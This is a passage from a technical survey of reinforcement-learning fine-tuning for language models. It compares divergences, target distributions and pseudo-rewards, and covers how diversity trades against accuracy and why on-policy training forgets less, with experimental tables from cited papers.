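| RL without a penalty, or MaxRL | Any mix of correct responses |
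| Conditional KL penalty | The base model's mix |
| Inverse probability scaling | Every correct outcome equally likely |
| Uniform-correct penalty | Every correct response equally likely |

Inverse probability scaling estimates an outcome's probability by its frequency in a group of samples. If one correct outcome appears six times in a group of eight and another appears twice, their scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4, so each outcome gets a total of 8. An outcome that doesn't appear gets nothing. Sinha and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers, and measured the percentage of those answers that the trained model found:

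| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the minimum probability used in the division, and the table shows the best result. The method also needs outcomes that repeat. If every solution in a group is a different text and counts as its own outcome, all of them have the same frequency, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction. If the outcome is only the final answer, all correct solutions to an ordinary mathematics problem have the same outcome, and the method does not preserve different lines of reasoning.

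Lochab and colleagues' penalty applies to whole solutions. Within each group, it shifts a fraction τ of the total credit for correct responses toward those to which the model assigns lower probability. With τ = 0.2, average pass@64 on five mathematics test sets was higher than under GRPO for all three models, rising from 74.8% to 78.3%, from 79.7% to 83.3% and from 68.4% to 73.2%. Pass@1 barely changed for two of the models and fell by two percentage points for the other.

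The uniform target probably explains little of those gains. The formula weights a correct response by the inverse of its probability, and the probabilities of two long solutions can easily differ by a factor of e¹⁰. Almost all of the redistributed credit then goes to the least likely correct response in the group. This counteracts the tendency of common answers to dominate, but falls far short of making every correct solution equally likely.

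## If the target is written down explicitly, does it matter which divergence is minimised?

In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses a reward and the target follows from it. The developer can also choose the target first and then train the model toward it with any suitable divergence. The divergence matters in practice because models fall short of their targets and some divergences give much noisier gradients than others.

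### Writing down a target

In Khalifa and colleagues' method, *generation with distributional control*, the developer picks features φᵢ of a response, such as whether it is about a woman, and sets the average value each feature should have. The target p is the distribution with those averages that is closest to the base model π_0, as measured by KL(p || π_0).

If a yes-or-no feature should average 1, every response must have it, and the target is the filtered model. If the feature should average 0.5, half the responses must have it, and the target usually has the form

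p(y) = P(y)/Z, with P(y) = π_0(y) exp(Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(y)),

where the λᵢ are weights to be solved for and Z is the sum of P over all responses.

Khalifa and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, which is odds of 0.08 to 1. To make half the biographies about women, the target must multiply those odds by 12.5, so λ = ln 12.5 = 2.53. Within each group, the biographies keep their relative probabilities.

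A reward on single responses can't specify this goal. Suppose each biography of a woman gets a reward of a and every other biography gets b. If a fraction s of the biographies are about women, the average reward is sa + (1 − s)b. This is highest when s is 0 or 1, unless a and b are equal, when every s is equally good. With a KL penalty, the best s can lie between 0 and 1, and the tilted distribution with β = 1 and a reward of 2.53 for biographies of women is exactly the target above. But the value 2.53 depends on both the goal and the base model. If the base model wrote about women 20% of the time, the same reward would result in 76% of biographies being about women.

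When several features overlap, the coefficients λᵢ have no simple formula. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the base model, weight each text y by exp(Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(y)), and compute the weighted average of each feature. They then adjust the λᵢ by gradient descent until these averages are close to the desired values. They reuse the same sample for every trial value of λ, because changing λ changes only the weights on the texts.

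After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women, short of the goal of 50%. Some of the shortfall may come from the target itself, because the search for λ stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows an error of ten percentage points for a single feature. This tolerance can't explain all the gaps, though. When the goal was 40% scientists and 40% artists, with 10% each for business and sport, the share of scientists rose from 1.5% to only 20%.

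### Training without samples from the target

One can't draw responses from P, so Khalifa and colleagues use the distributional policy gradient, which reweights samples from elsewhere. With samples from the model itself, the forward-KL gradient is

∇KL(p || π_θ) = −E_{y∼p}[∇ln π_θ(y)] = −E_{y∼π_θ}[(p(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇ln π_θ(y)].

Computing p requires Z, which the same samples can estimate, since

Z = Σ P(y) = E_{y∼π_θ}[P(y)/π_θ(y)].

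Suppose a base model gives three responses probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and only the last two pass a check. Then P is (0, 0.3, 0.2) and Z is 0.5, the base model's pass rate. If the model being trained currently gives them probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the ratios of P to these probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.5, and their average over the model's samples is again 0.5.

Weighting by P/π_θ is very different from using P as a reward. Khalifa and colleagues tried both to train a model to write very positive text. With P as the reward, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. Maximising P means finding the single response where P is highest. The ratio P/π_θ falls as a response becomes more common, so training does not push the model to keep repeating it.

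The weights p/π_θ average 1 over the model's samples. Korbak and colleagues showed that subtracting a baseline from them makes training more stable. With a baseline of 1, every adjusted weight is zero once the model matches the target, so the noise disappears, as it does in on-policy distillation.

In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use importance weights to minimise forward KL to the tilted distribution. They train diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in any order rather than left to right. They divide each weight by the total for that prompt, which amounts to estimating Z from the same few samples. These weights are never negative, so without a baseline, training raises the probability of every sampled response, including wrong ones. This method has trouble with small batches, and their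 main remedy is to subtract a baseline from the weights. Their models were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than those trained with earlier reinforcement-learning methods for diffusion models. But those methods also used cruder estimates of a response's probability, so the gain may not come from forward KL alone.

### One gradient for many divergences

Go and colleagues extended the method to every *f-divergence*. Let f be a convex function of positive numbers with f(1) = 0. If the target gives every response a positive probability, the f-divergence is

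D_f(π_θ || p) = Σ p(y) f(π_θ(y)/p(y)).

The ratio π_θ/p averages 1 over the target's samples, so by convexity the sum is at least f(1), which is zero. (If the target rules some responses out, there is an extra term for the probability the model gives them, and for reverse KL that term is infinite.)

When one differentiates the sum, the factor p cancels:

∇D_f = Σ f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) ∇π_θ(y) = E_{y∼π_θ}[f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) ∇ln π_θ(y)].

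This is an ordinary policy gradient in which −f′(π_θ/p) replaces the reward. Go and colleagues call it a *pseudo-reward* because it depends on the model and changes during training. In the table, u stands for p(y)/π_θ(y), so u is large for responses that the model gives too rarely. Constants are chosen so that the smooth pseudo-rewards are zero at u = 1, where model and target agree.

| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | At u = 100 | At u = 0.01 | As u → 0 |
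|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −ln t | u − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | t ln t | ln u | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Total variation | abs(t − 1)/2 | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t ln[2t/(t+1)] + ln[2/(t+1)] | ln[(1 + u)/2] | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Forward KL gives very large pseudo-rewards to responses that the model produces far less often than the target does, but only mildly penalises responses that are rare under the target. Reverse KL's penalty for those rare responses has no limit. The pseudo-reward for total variation depends only on whether the model produces a response too rarely or too often, which makes it robust to extreme probability ratios. However, it still jumps between ½ and −½ close to the target, where the correct update is almost zero. Jensen–Shannon is the sum of the KL divergences from p and from π_θ to an even mixture of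 the two. Its pseudo-reward grows slowly for responses the model produces too rarely, as with reverse KL, and has a floor for those it produces too often, as with forward KL.

A pseudo-reward has an effect only when the model produces the response. Suppose the target gives some response half the time and the model gives it once in a thousand tries, so u = 500. Multiplying each pseudo-reward by the response's probability gives its average push:

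| | Pseudo-reward | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 499 | 0.499 |
| Reverse KL | 6.2 | 0.006 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 5.5 | 0.006 |

Only forward KL pushes the model strongly to recover a response it has nearly lost. But it does so through a single huge update about once in a thousand samples, and a batch of 512 will contain no such sample 60% of the time. These rare updates give forward KL both its broad coverage and its noise. Jensen–Shannon avoids the noise but is hardly better than reverse KL at recovering lost responses.

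The divergences also differ in how much an error in Z matters. Under forward KL, the error rescales the sample weights, which gives some prompts too much influence when each prompt has its own target. Under reverse KL, it adds a constant to the pseudo-reward, which a baseline removes. Under the other two, it shifts the point at which the pseudo-reward changes sign, so the method may discourage responses that are still too rare.

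### The comparison on GPT-2

In 2023, Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly using the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). The models are small by current standards, but the comparison is informative because the target stays fixed and only the divergence changes. The tasks included writing positive text, using a given word, balancing the genders mentioned in biographies, and summarising news articles without introducing new names. The researchers measured each trained model's distance from the target under every divergence they could compute, how well it met the task's goal, and its entropy.

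The method that minimised a given divergence often did not achieve the best score on it. When the goal was to use a particular word, training on forward KL gave a worse result than the alternatives even when measured by forward KL. Its pseudo-rewards varied greatly, as the arithmetic above would suggest for words that GPT-2 used as rarely as eight times in a million texts. Larger batches reduced the noise but didn't close the gap.

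Minimising reverse KL failed in a different way. On the positive-text task, where it is equivalent to RLHF with β = 0.1, it produced the highest reward and the lowest reverse KL, but it also had low entropy and did not reduce the other three divergences. The other methods reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. Total variation was weakest in a task that adjusted the tone of text about Muslims, where the starting model was already near the target.

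Go and colleagues also tested a target that the model could match exactly, a pretrained network with the same architecture. Forward KL still lagged and was still noisy, so misspecification can't be its main problem. With reverse KL, the model lost a lot of entropy early but later recovered it and covered the rest of the target. This suggests that the lasting loss of variety under reverse KL in the other tasks depends on misspecification.

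On the positive-text task, the differences between methods persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Reward rose steadily with model size, and the methods kept roughly the same order. Go and colleagues take this as a sign that the results will carry over to larger models, which is a long extrapolation. They recommend Jensen–Shannon as a default because, in every task where they compared reward and variety, no other method beat it on both.

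### A dial between accuracy and coverage

*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, by Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, applies the same approach to a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The target is the filtered model. Reverse KL to this target is infinite, so they use *α-divergences*, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 toward reverse KL at α = 1. Up to constants, the pseudo-reward is

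(p(y)/π_θ(y))^(1−α) − 1.

Let ρ again be the model's pass rate and π_θ⁺ the model conditioned on passing. For α between 0 and 1, they prove that

D_α(π_θ || p) = (1 − ρ^α)/[α(1 − α)] + ρ^α D_α(π_θ⁺ || p).

The first term penalises failures, and the second penalises changes to the mix of correct answers. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit but the second doesn't, so α determines how many failures are acceptable in exchange for variety.

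For example, suppose the filtered model gives two correct answers equally often. One candidate always gives the same correct answer. Another gives both equally often but sometimes fails. The second candidate has the lower divergence if its pass rate is above 0.5^((1−α)/α):

| α | Pass rate needed to beat the one-answer model |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 93% |
| 0.999 | 99.93% |

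At α = 0.25, a model can fail more than four times out of five and still be closer to the target than one that never fails but no longer produces one of the correct answers. At α = 0.999, the divergence ranks models almost entirely by pass rate, as in Dymetman's analysis of small β. The update is almost the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a ratio raised to the power 0.001 is close to 1 for any correct proof.

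Kruszewski and colleagues trained on about 10,000 theorems and kept 200 others for testing. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote four proofs for each of 128 theorems. The four proofs also supplied the estimate of Z for that theorem. This sounds far too few, but a more careful estimate from 128 proofs by the base model gave no clear benefit. They capped the pseudo-reward at 10, without which training at small α was unstable, so α = 0 is only approximately forward KL. Results on the test theorems, in percent:

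| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

The evidence for the overall trade-off is convincing. As α rises, the model proves more theorems on the first attempt but fewer when given 256 attempts. The lemmas used in its proofs also become less varied. In one case, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all sixteen attempts.

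The finer differences are much less certain. With 200 theorems, half a percentage point is one theorem, so the model trained with α = 0.25 proved four more theorems than the base model at pass@256. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 lost nine theorems, which is hard to attribute to such a small change in the divergence. Ordinary GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs did about as well as α = 0.9, so developers who want a better balance don't necessarily need a new divergence.

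No setting came close to the filtered model, which would pass every time. Low α is attractive here because Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, so only one of 256 attempts has to succeed. Someone who sees only the first answer would prefer GRPO or a high α.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes from the divergence and not from the target. Their sweep over α supports the claim about the divergence, since the stated target is the same throughout. The sweep doesn't show whether low α preserves variety by changing the optimum or by changing the path of training. To find out, they suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path would be responsible.

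Developers can also change the divergence used to penalise the model for moving away from the base model. Li, Zhou and colleagues do this with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, and report improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k. But changing the penalty also changes the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise, so these gains are weak evidence about which divergence works best for a fixed target.

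### Goals for the distribution of answers

Developers may care how often a model gives each final answer but not which reasoning leads to it. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, write the objective as

R(ν) + β KL(π_θ || π_0), to be minimised,

where ν is the model's distribution over final answers and R is any convex function of it. R could be the negative entropy of the answers, to encourage variety, or it could be zero when the distribution meets a safety requirement and infinite when it doesn't.

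The difficulty is that the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that ends in it. Mohri and colleagues avoid computing this sum by using the fact that a convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes. A tangent plane is linear in the probabilities, so it acts like an ordinary reward for each answer. They write that reward as β ln q(z), where q is a second distribution over answers. For a fixed q, the best model is

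π(y) ∝ π_0(y) q(answer of y),

which is a tilted distribution. When the model changes, the tangent plane changes, and so does q. The result is a game in which the model minimises an objective and q maximises it. At the equilibrium, the model is the optimum of the original problem.

With negative entropy, β = 1, and a base model that gives two answers 90% and 10% of the time, the optimum is proportional to the square root of the base probabilities, which gives 75% and 25%. At this optimum, q is inversely proportional to how often the model gives each answer, so it is (0.25, 0.75). Multiplying the base probabilities (0.9, 0.1) by q and renormalising gives (0.75, 0.25) again. The target moves as the model changes, but unlike the current model conditioned on success, it has a unique endpoint, because the KL penalty keeps the base model in the objective.

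Updating q and the model in small steps avoids a cycle. If each jumped straight to its best response, the model would alternate between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) forever.

For a requirement like "half the biographies should be about women", the same approach raises the reward for biographies of women when there are too few and lowers it when there are too many. Khalifa and colleagues compute that reward once, before training. Adjusting it during training corrects for a model that falls short of its target.

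The language-model experiments test a different goal, which is to make a model's own answers agree with each other when no correct answer is given. Across three models of about 3 billion parameters each, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 3.2 to 9.2 percentage points. This is useful evidence that the algorithm works, but rewarding agreement makes answers less varied. The support for the variety and safety applications is mainly theoretical.

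A sequel, *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), examines the bias that arises when these rewards are estimated from small groups of samples. Suppose an answer's true frequency is 0.5, but the observed frequency is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. The observed frequencies average to the true value, but their logarithms average to −0.84 instead of −0.69. The sequel constructs unbiased estimators for divergences whose rewards are polynomials in the frequencies, such as squared distance. It proves that no unbiased estimator exists for KL, and that the smallest possible bias shrinks as the inverse square of the group size.

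### Matching proportions and solving problems at once

Squared distance nevertheless did poorly in *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. The calibration in the paper's subtitle means controlling the proportions of different outputs, not making a model's stated confidence accurate. For each prompt, the method samples a group of responses, sorts them into categories, and rewards each response according to how its category's frequency compares with the target. For example, if a fifth of solutions should be in Hindi but only one of sixteen sampled solutions is, that solution receives a reward of 0.14 under squared distance, 1.2 under reverse KL and 2.2 under forward KL.

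The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two target distributions over five categories. One was uniform, and the other gave zero probability to two categories and a third to each of the rest. In a simple task, the model had to name one of five items, such as an ocean, and every choice was correct. Forward KL matched the target most closely on every measure and in every version of the task. However, it produced more invalid answers than Jensen–Shannon, which was the better compromise between matching the target and giving valid answers. A model of this size can surely represent a choice among five items, so the differences probably come from training rather than misspecification.

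The ranking changed when the model also had to solve problems. It could write mathematics solutions in five human languages, or programs in five programming languages, and a weighted sum rewarded both correctness and the right proportions. Training on correctness alone had made the model favour Chinese on one mathematics set, Spanish on the other, and Python for programming. With the proportions included, reverse KL gave the closest match in five of six cases. For the target with two excluded categories, the median Jensen–Shannon distances were:

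| Task | Squared distance | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| Programming | 0.095 | 0.006 |

Controlling the proportions lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Some of that loss is unavoidable when the target excludes the model's strongest languages.

Squared distance may have done poorly partly because of its scale. Near an even split over five categories, either KL reward is about five times as large as the squared-distance reward for the same error, so giving each the same weight relative to correctness favours the KL divergences. On the target with excluded categories, squared distance had a worse fit but higher accuracy, as one would expect if its weight were too low. Scale doesn't explain everything, since reverse KL beat forward KL and Jensen–Shannon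 on that target in both fit and accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues say that their experiments don't identify why the ranking changed.

None of the four rewards can bring back a category that has disappeared from the samples. If all sixteen solutions are in English, they get the same reward for their language, and GRPO cancels it by comparing solutions within the group. Kulkarni and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on all five languages to make losing a language less likely, but in some runs a language that should have been common still fell below 2% of solutions.

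## Why does training on the model's own samples cause less forgetting?

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A target distribution covers only the prompts in the training set, so it doesn't specify what should happen to the model's other abilities. Two methods with the same target can still affect those abilities very differently.

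*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first sampled five answers to each question from the model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. The second used GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. With β this small, both methods have almost exactly the same target distribution, which is the original model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Average accuracy on other tasks fell by 14.0 percentage points after fine-tuning and by 0.5 points after GRPO.

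Four explanations for this kind of gap are common, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Direction of the KL | Reverse KL forgets less than forward KL, wherever the samples come from |
| Large gradients on unlikely tokens | Fine-tuning on text that the model already finds likely forgets little |
| Sparse parameter updates | RL forgets more if its updates become dense |
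| Nearest solution | Methods that end equally close to the base model forget equally little, on-policy or not |

### The direction of the KL

Chen and colleagues used bell curves to show why supervised fine-tuning might not preserve old behaviour better than RL does, even though it minimises forward KL, which is mass-covering. Their target had an old peak with 75% of the probability and a new peak with 25%. A model with only one bell curve, starting on the old peak, did forget less under forward KL. By the time it had learned the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 under reverse KL.

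The result changed when the model had a second, spare bell curve. Training with reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the other largely unchanged. Training with forward KL took probability away from the old peak, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the two-curve model. Even there, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the spare curve started further from the new peak.

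*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result for a similar two-peak model. If training minimises forward KL on new data alone, the optimal weight on the old peak is zero. This follows from the target rather than the direction of the KL, because when the target is the new peak alone, every divergence is zero only if the old peak has no weight. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) raises the same problem with a comparison in which the forward-KL objective fits only new data while the reverse-KL objective fits a mixture that includes old behaviour.

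The direction of the KL also doesn't easily explain the results of RL without a KL penalty. An earlier section showed that this training follows the gradient of a forward KL from a moving target. But Chen and colleagues found about the same balance of learning and forgetting with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

### Unlikely tokens and sparse updates

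Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 every time it appears in the data. When the model generates its own samples, it picks that token only once in a hundred times, so the average push is about 0.01. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a June 2026 post by nrehiew, cites work by Diao and colleagues, who found many tokens in fine-tuning data to which the model assigned low probability while confidently predicting a different token.

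If these tokens cause forgetting, on-policy data helps by leaving most of them out, so this explanation is compatible with the idea that on-policy sampling is what matters. But it doesn't easily explain the opening example, where fine-tuning on the model's own answers caused slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model (14.0 points against 11.9).

Lai and colleagues proposed another explanation, that GRPO reduces forgetting by scaling its updates using the rewards within a group. Chen and colleagues tested this with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without that scaling. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing on other tasks with either algorithm, but lost 38.5 points with supervised fine-tuning. However, the model gained only 8.6 points on MMLU with REINFORCE, compared with 14.6 with GRPO.

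Mukherjee and colleagues observed that RL changes only a small share of a model's parameters, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traced this to rounding. Developers often store parameters in bfloat16, a number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2% of a parameter's value. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a more precise format, the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the parameters, and performance stayed the same.

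Sparse updates, in which few parameters change much, can also be harmful. *OPD through a distributional lens* (ibusnowden, 2026) found sparse updates in every on-policy run it examined, including a distillation run that had reduced the student's accuracy to 4.7%. Undoing the smallest 95% of the changes raised accuracy to 24.2%. The experiment didn't measure forgetting.

### RL's Razor

A new task can be solved in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that on-policy RL tends to find a solution close to the base model, and that this closeness is what limits forgetting. They call the first claim *RL's Razor* and support it with a theorem about a single prompt, a finite set of responses and a pass-or-fail reward.

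The theorem treats RL as a repetition of two steps. One conditions the current model on passing, which gives the always-passing distribution closest to it. The other fits the model to that distribution by minimising forward KL. The theorem assumes that

- the possible models form an exponential family that gives every response a positive probability;
- at least one of them always passes;
- every fit is exact, or the errors have a finite sum.

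Training then converges to the always-passing model in the family with the smallest KL(π || π_0).

The first two assumptions are incompatible if taken literally, because a model that gives every response a positive probability will sometimes fail, unless every response passes. The theorem therefore has to be restated to allow limits. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family.

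In practice, training takes small gradient steps instead of fitting the target exactly, which also affects how far the model moves. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. Among models that answer correctly 99% of the time, the closest to this one has a KL divergence of 0.86 from it. RL with plain gradient ascent favours the more common correct answer, as an earlier section showed, and ends about 1.02 away. A model fine-tuned to give the rarer correct answer 99% of the time ends 2.2 away. So in this example RL misses the nearest solution, but it stays much closer to the original model than fine-tuning on an unusual correct answer does.

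### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

To test the link with forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO (or a simpler RL algorithm for the robot) without a KL penalty. For each method, they trained many models with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between performance on the new and old tasks. RL barely affected performance on the old tasks, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it more as performance on the new task improved.

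The chemistry experiments also separated the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of learning from wrong answers. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that trained against wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the source of the samples explains the difference in forgetting. It is also further evidence that the direction of the KL is not the cause, since training only on correct samples is a series of forward-KL steps.

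Training large models repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor of forgetting in a small network. The network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so each image had several correct answers. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A quadratic curve in KL(π_0 || π_θ), measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. Total variation distance explained 80%, and no measure of parameter change explained more than 58%. For the language models, the KL explained 71%.

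Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than RL when it was given the closest correct target. Its labels were drawn from the filtered model, which is the pretrained network conditioned on naming a digit of the right kind. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Neither method samples from the model as it trains, so on-policy sampling isn't necessary for good retention if the developer can find a nearby target in some other way.

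The KL was a weaker predictor in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so it explained about 27% of the variation. In the opening example, fine-tuning on the model's own answers led to a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while fine-tuning on the larger model's answers led to a higher KL of 9.2 but a smaller loss. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the model's internals for what the KL doesn't capture, and finds that RL preserves more of the groups of attention heads that the base model relied on, although RL also learns the new task more slowly.

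### Students that forget less than their teachers

nrehiew's experiment tests whether a student inherits its teacher's forgetting. The task is to fix a bug in a function without rewriting anything else. nrehiew trained one teacher with supervised fine-tuning and another with RL, then used on-policy distillation to train a student from each. The editing tests used types of bug that were absent from training, and the programming problems in LiveCodeBench measured general coding ability.

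| Model | Bugs fixed | Unnecessary editing (lower is better) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised teacher | 0.775 | 0.450 | 0.286 |
| RL teacher | 0.792 | 0.063 | 0.320 |
| Student of the supervised teacher | 0.800 | 0.059 | 0.297 |
| Student of the RL teacher | 0.787 | 0.055 | 0.314 |

The student of the supervised teacher is clearly better at editing than its teacher, and the gap in unnecessary editing is much too large to be chance. A student can therefore learn a skill from a teacher that generalises poorly without generalising poorly itself. A target defined on the training prompts can't explain this difference, because the two models may have behaved alike on those prompts.

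The evidence on forgetting is much weaker. The student of the supervised teacher scored only 0.011 higher than its teacher on LiveCodeBench. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of a single score near 0.3 would be about 0.014. The students' scores are also in the same order as their teachers', so the teacher may still matter. The post doesn't give the base model's LiveCodeBench score or results from repeated runs. It also doesn't include a student trained off-policy from either teacher, so any reduction in forgetting could come from on-policy sampling or from a gentler second round of training.

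Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, offers a general account of such results. The central variable is the distribution of *states*, meaning the prompt plus the text so far, on which the model receives feedback. A teacher can perform badly because it tends to write itself into bad states, yet still give useful advice when a student reaches better ones. Nie predicts that on-policy students can therefore outperform damaged teachers, and tested this by training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on grade-school mathematics. One supervised run used mild settings and another used deliberately harsh ones. Accuracy in percent:

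| Model | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Harsh supervised fine-tuning | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| On-policy student of the mild model | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| On-policy student of the harsh model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| RL | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student of the harsh model did better than its teacher on all three tests. The two models' text had drifted almost equally far from the base model's by one measure, so that measure didn't predict which model would forget more. However, this is a crude test, because the measure compared only the words in the text.

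The mild run is a problem for a strong version of Nie's account. Its model forgot almost nothing and learned more than the RL model did, although all its training text came from a dataset. The on-policy student of that model learned no more and scored slightly lower on both other tests. Nie therefore presents the account as a claim about stressful training, not about supervised fine-tuning in general. The distillation results also depend on the form of the feedback. When the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, the student's mathematics score fell to 4.0%. In the successful runs, the student was trained on short continuations of its own text, written by the teacher.

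### The learning rate can matter more

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran the comparison missing from the previous two experiments. They distilled the same teachers into small students while separately varying the source of the text, the direction of the KL at each token, and the learning rate. In the main Llama experiments, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The source of the text made much less difference. In a sweep of learning rates on arithmetic puzzles, the off-policy students forgot slightly less than the on-policy ones in nearly every matched comparison.

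With forward KL, the lower learning rate prevented most of the forgetting with little or no loss of accuracy on the new task. On-policy training did have other benefits, such as raising accuracy on a harder version of the puzzles by 10 to 15 percentage points. The student models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and most tasks needed only short responses, so on-policy sampling may matter more for larger models and longer reasoning.

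The learning rate may also explain much of the original gap. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited the case where Chen and colleagues found the most severe forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a tool-use task, reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered its score on the new task by one point but preserved nine points on old tasks.

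Joshi and colleagues then chose the settings for each method by adding its gain on the new task to its change on old tasks. They compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that can see the demonstration. Changes are in percentage points:

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
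|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods did about equally well on the first two tasks, but self-distillation did clearly better on the bar exam. With the loss on old tasks limited to three points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam, while supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3. Self-distillation also avoided severe forgetting over a wider range of learning rates, though it too forgot catastrophically when the rate was high enough. For both methods, most of the lost accuracy was on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Multiple-choice scores were fairly stable, so the models may have kept knowledge that they could no longer use well.

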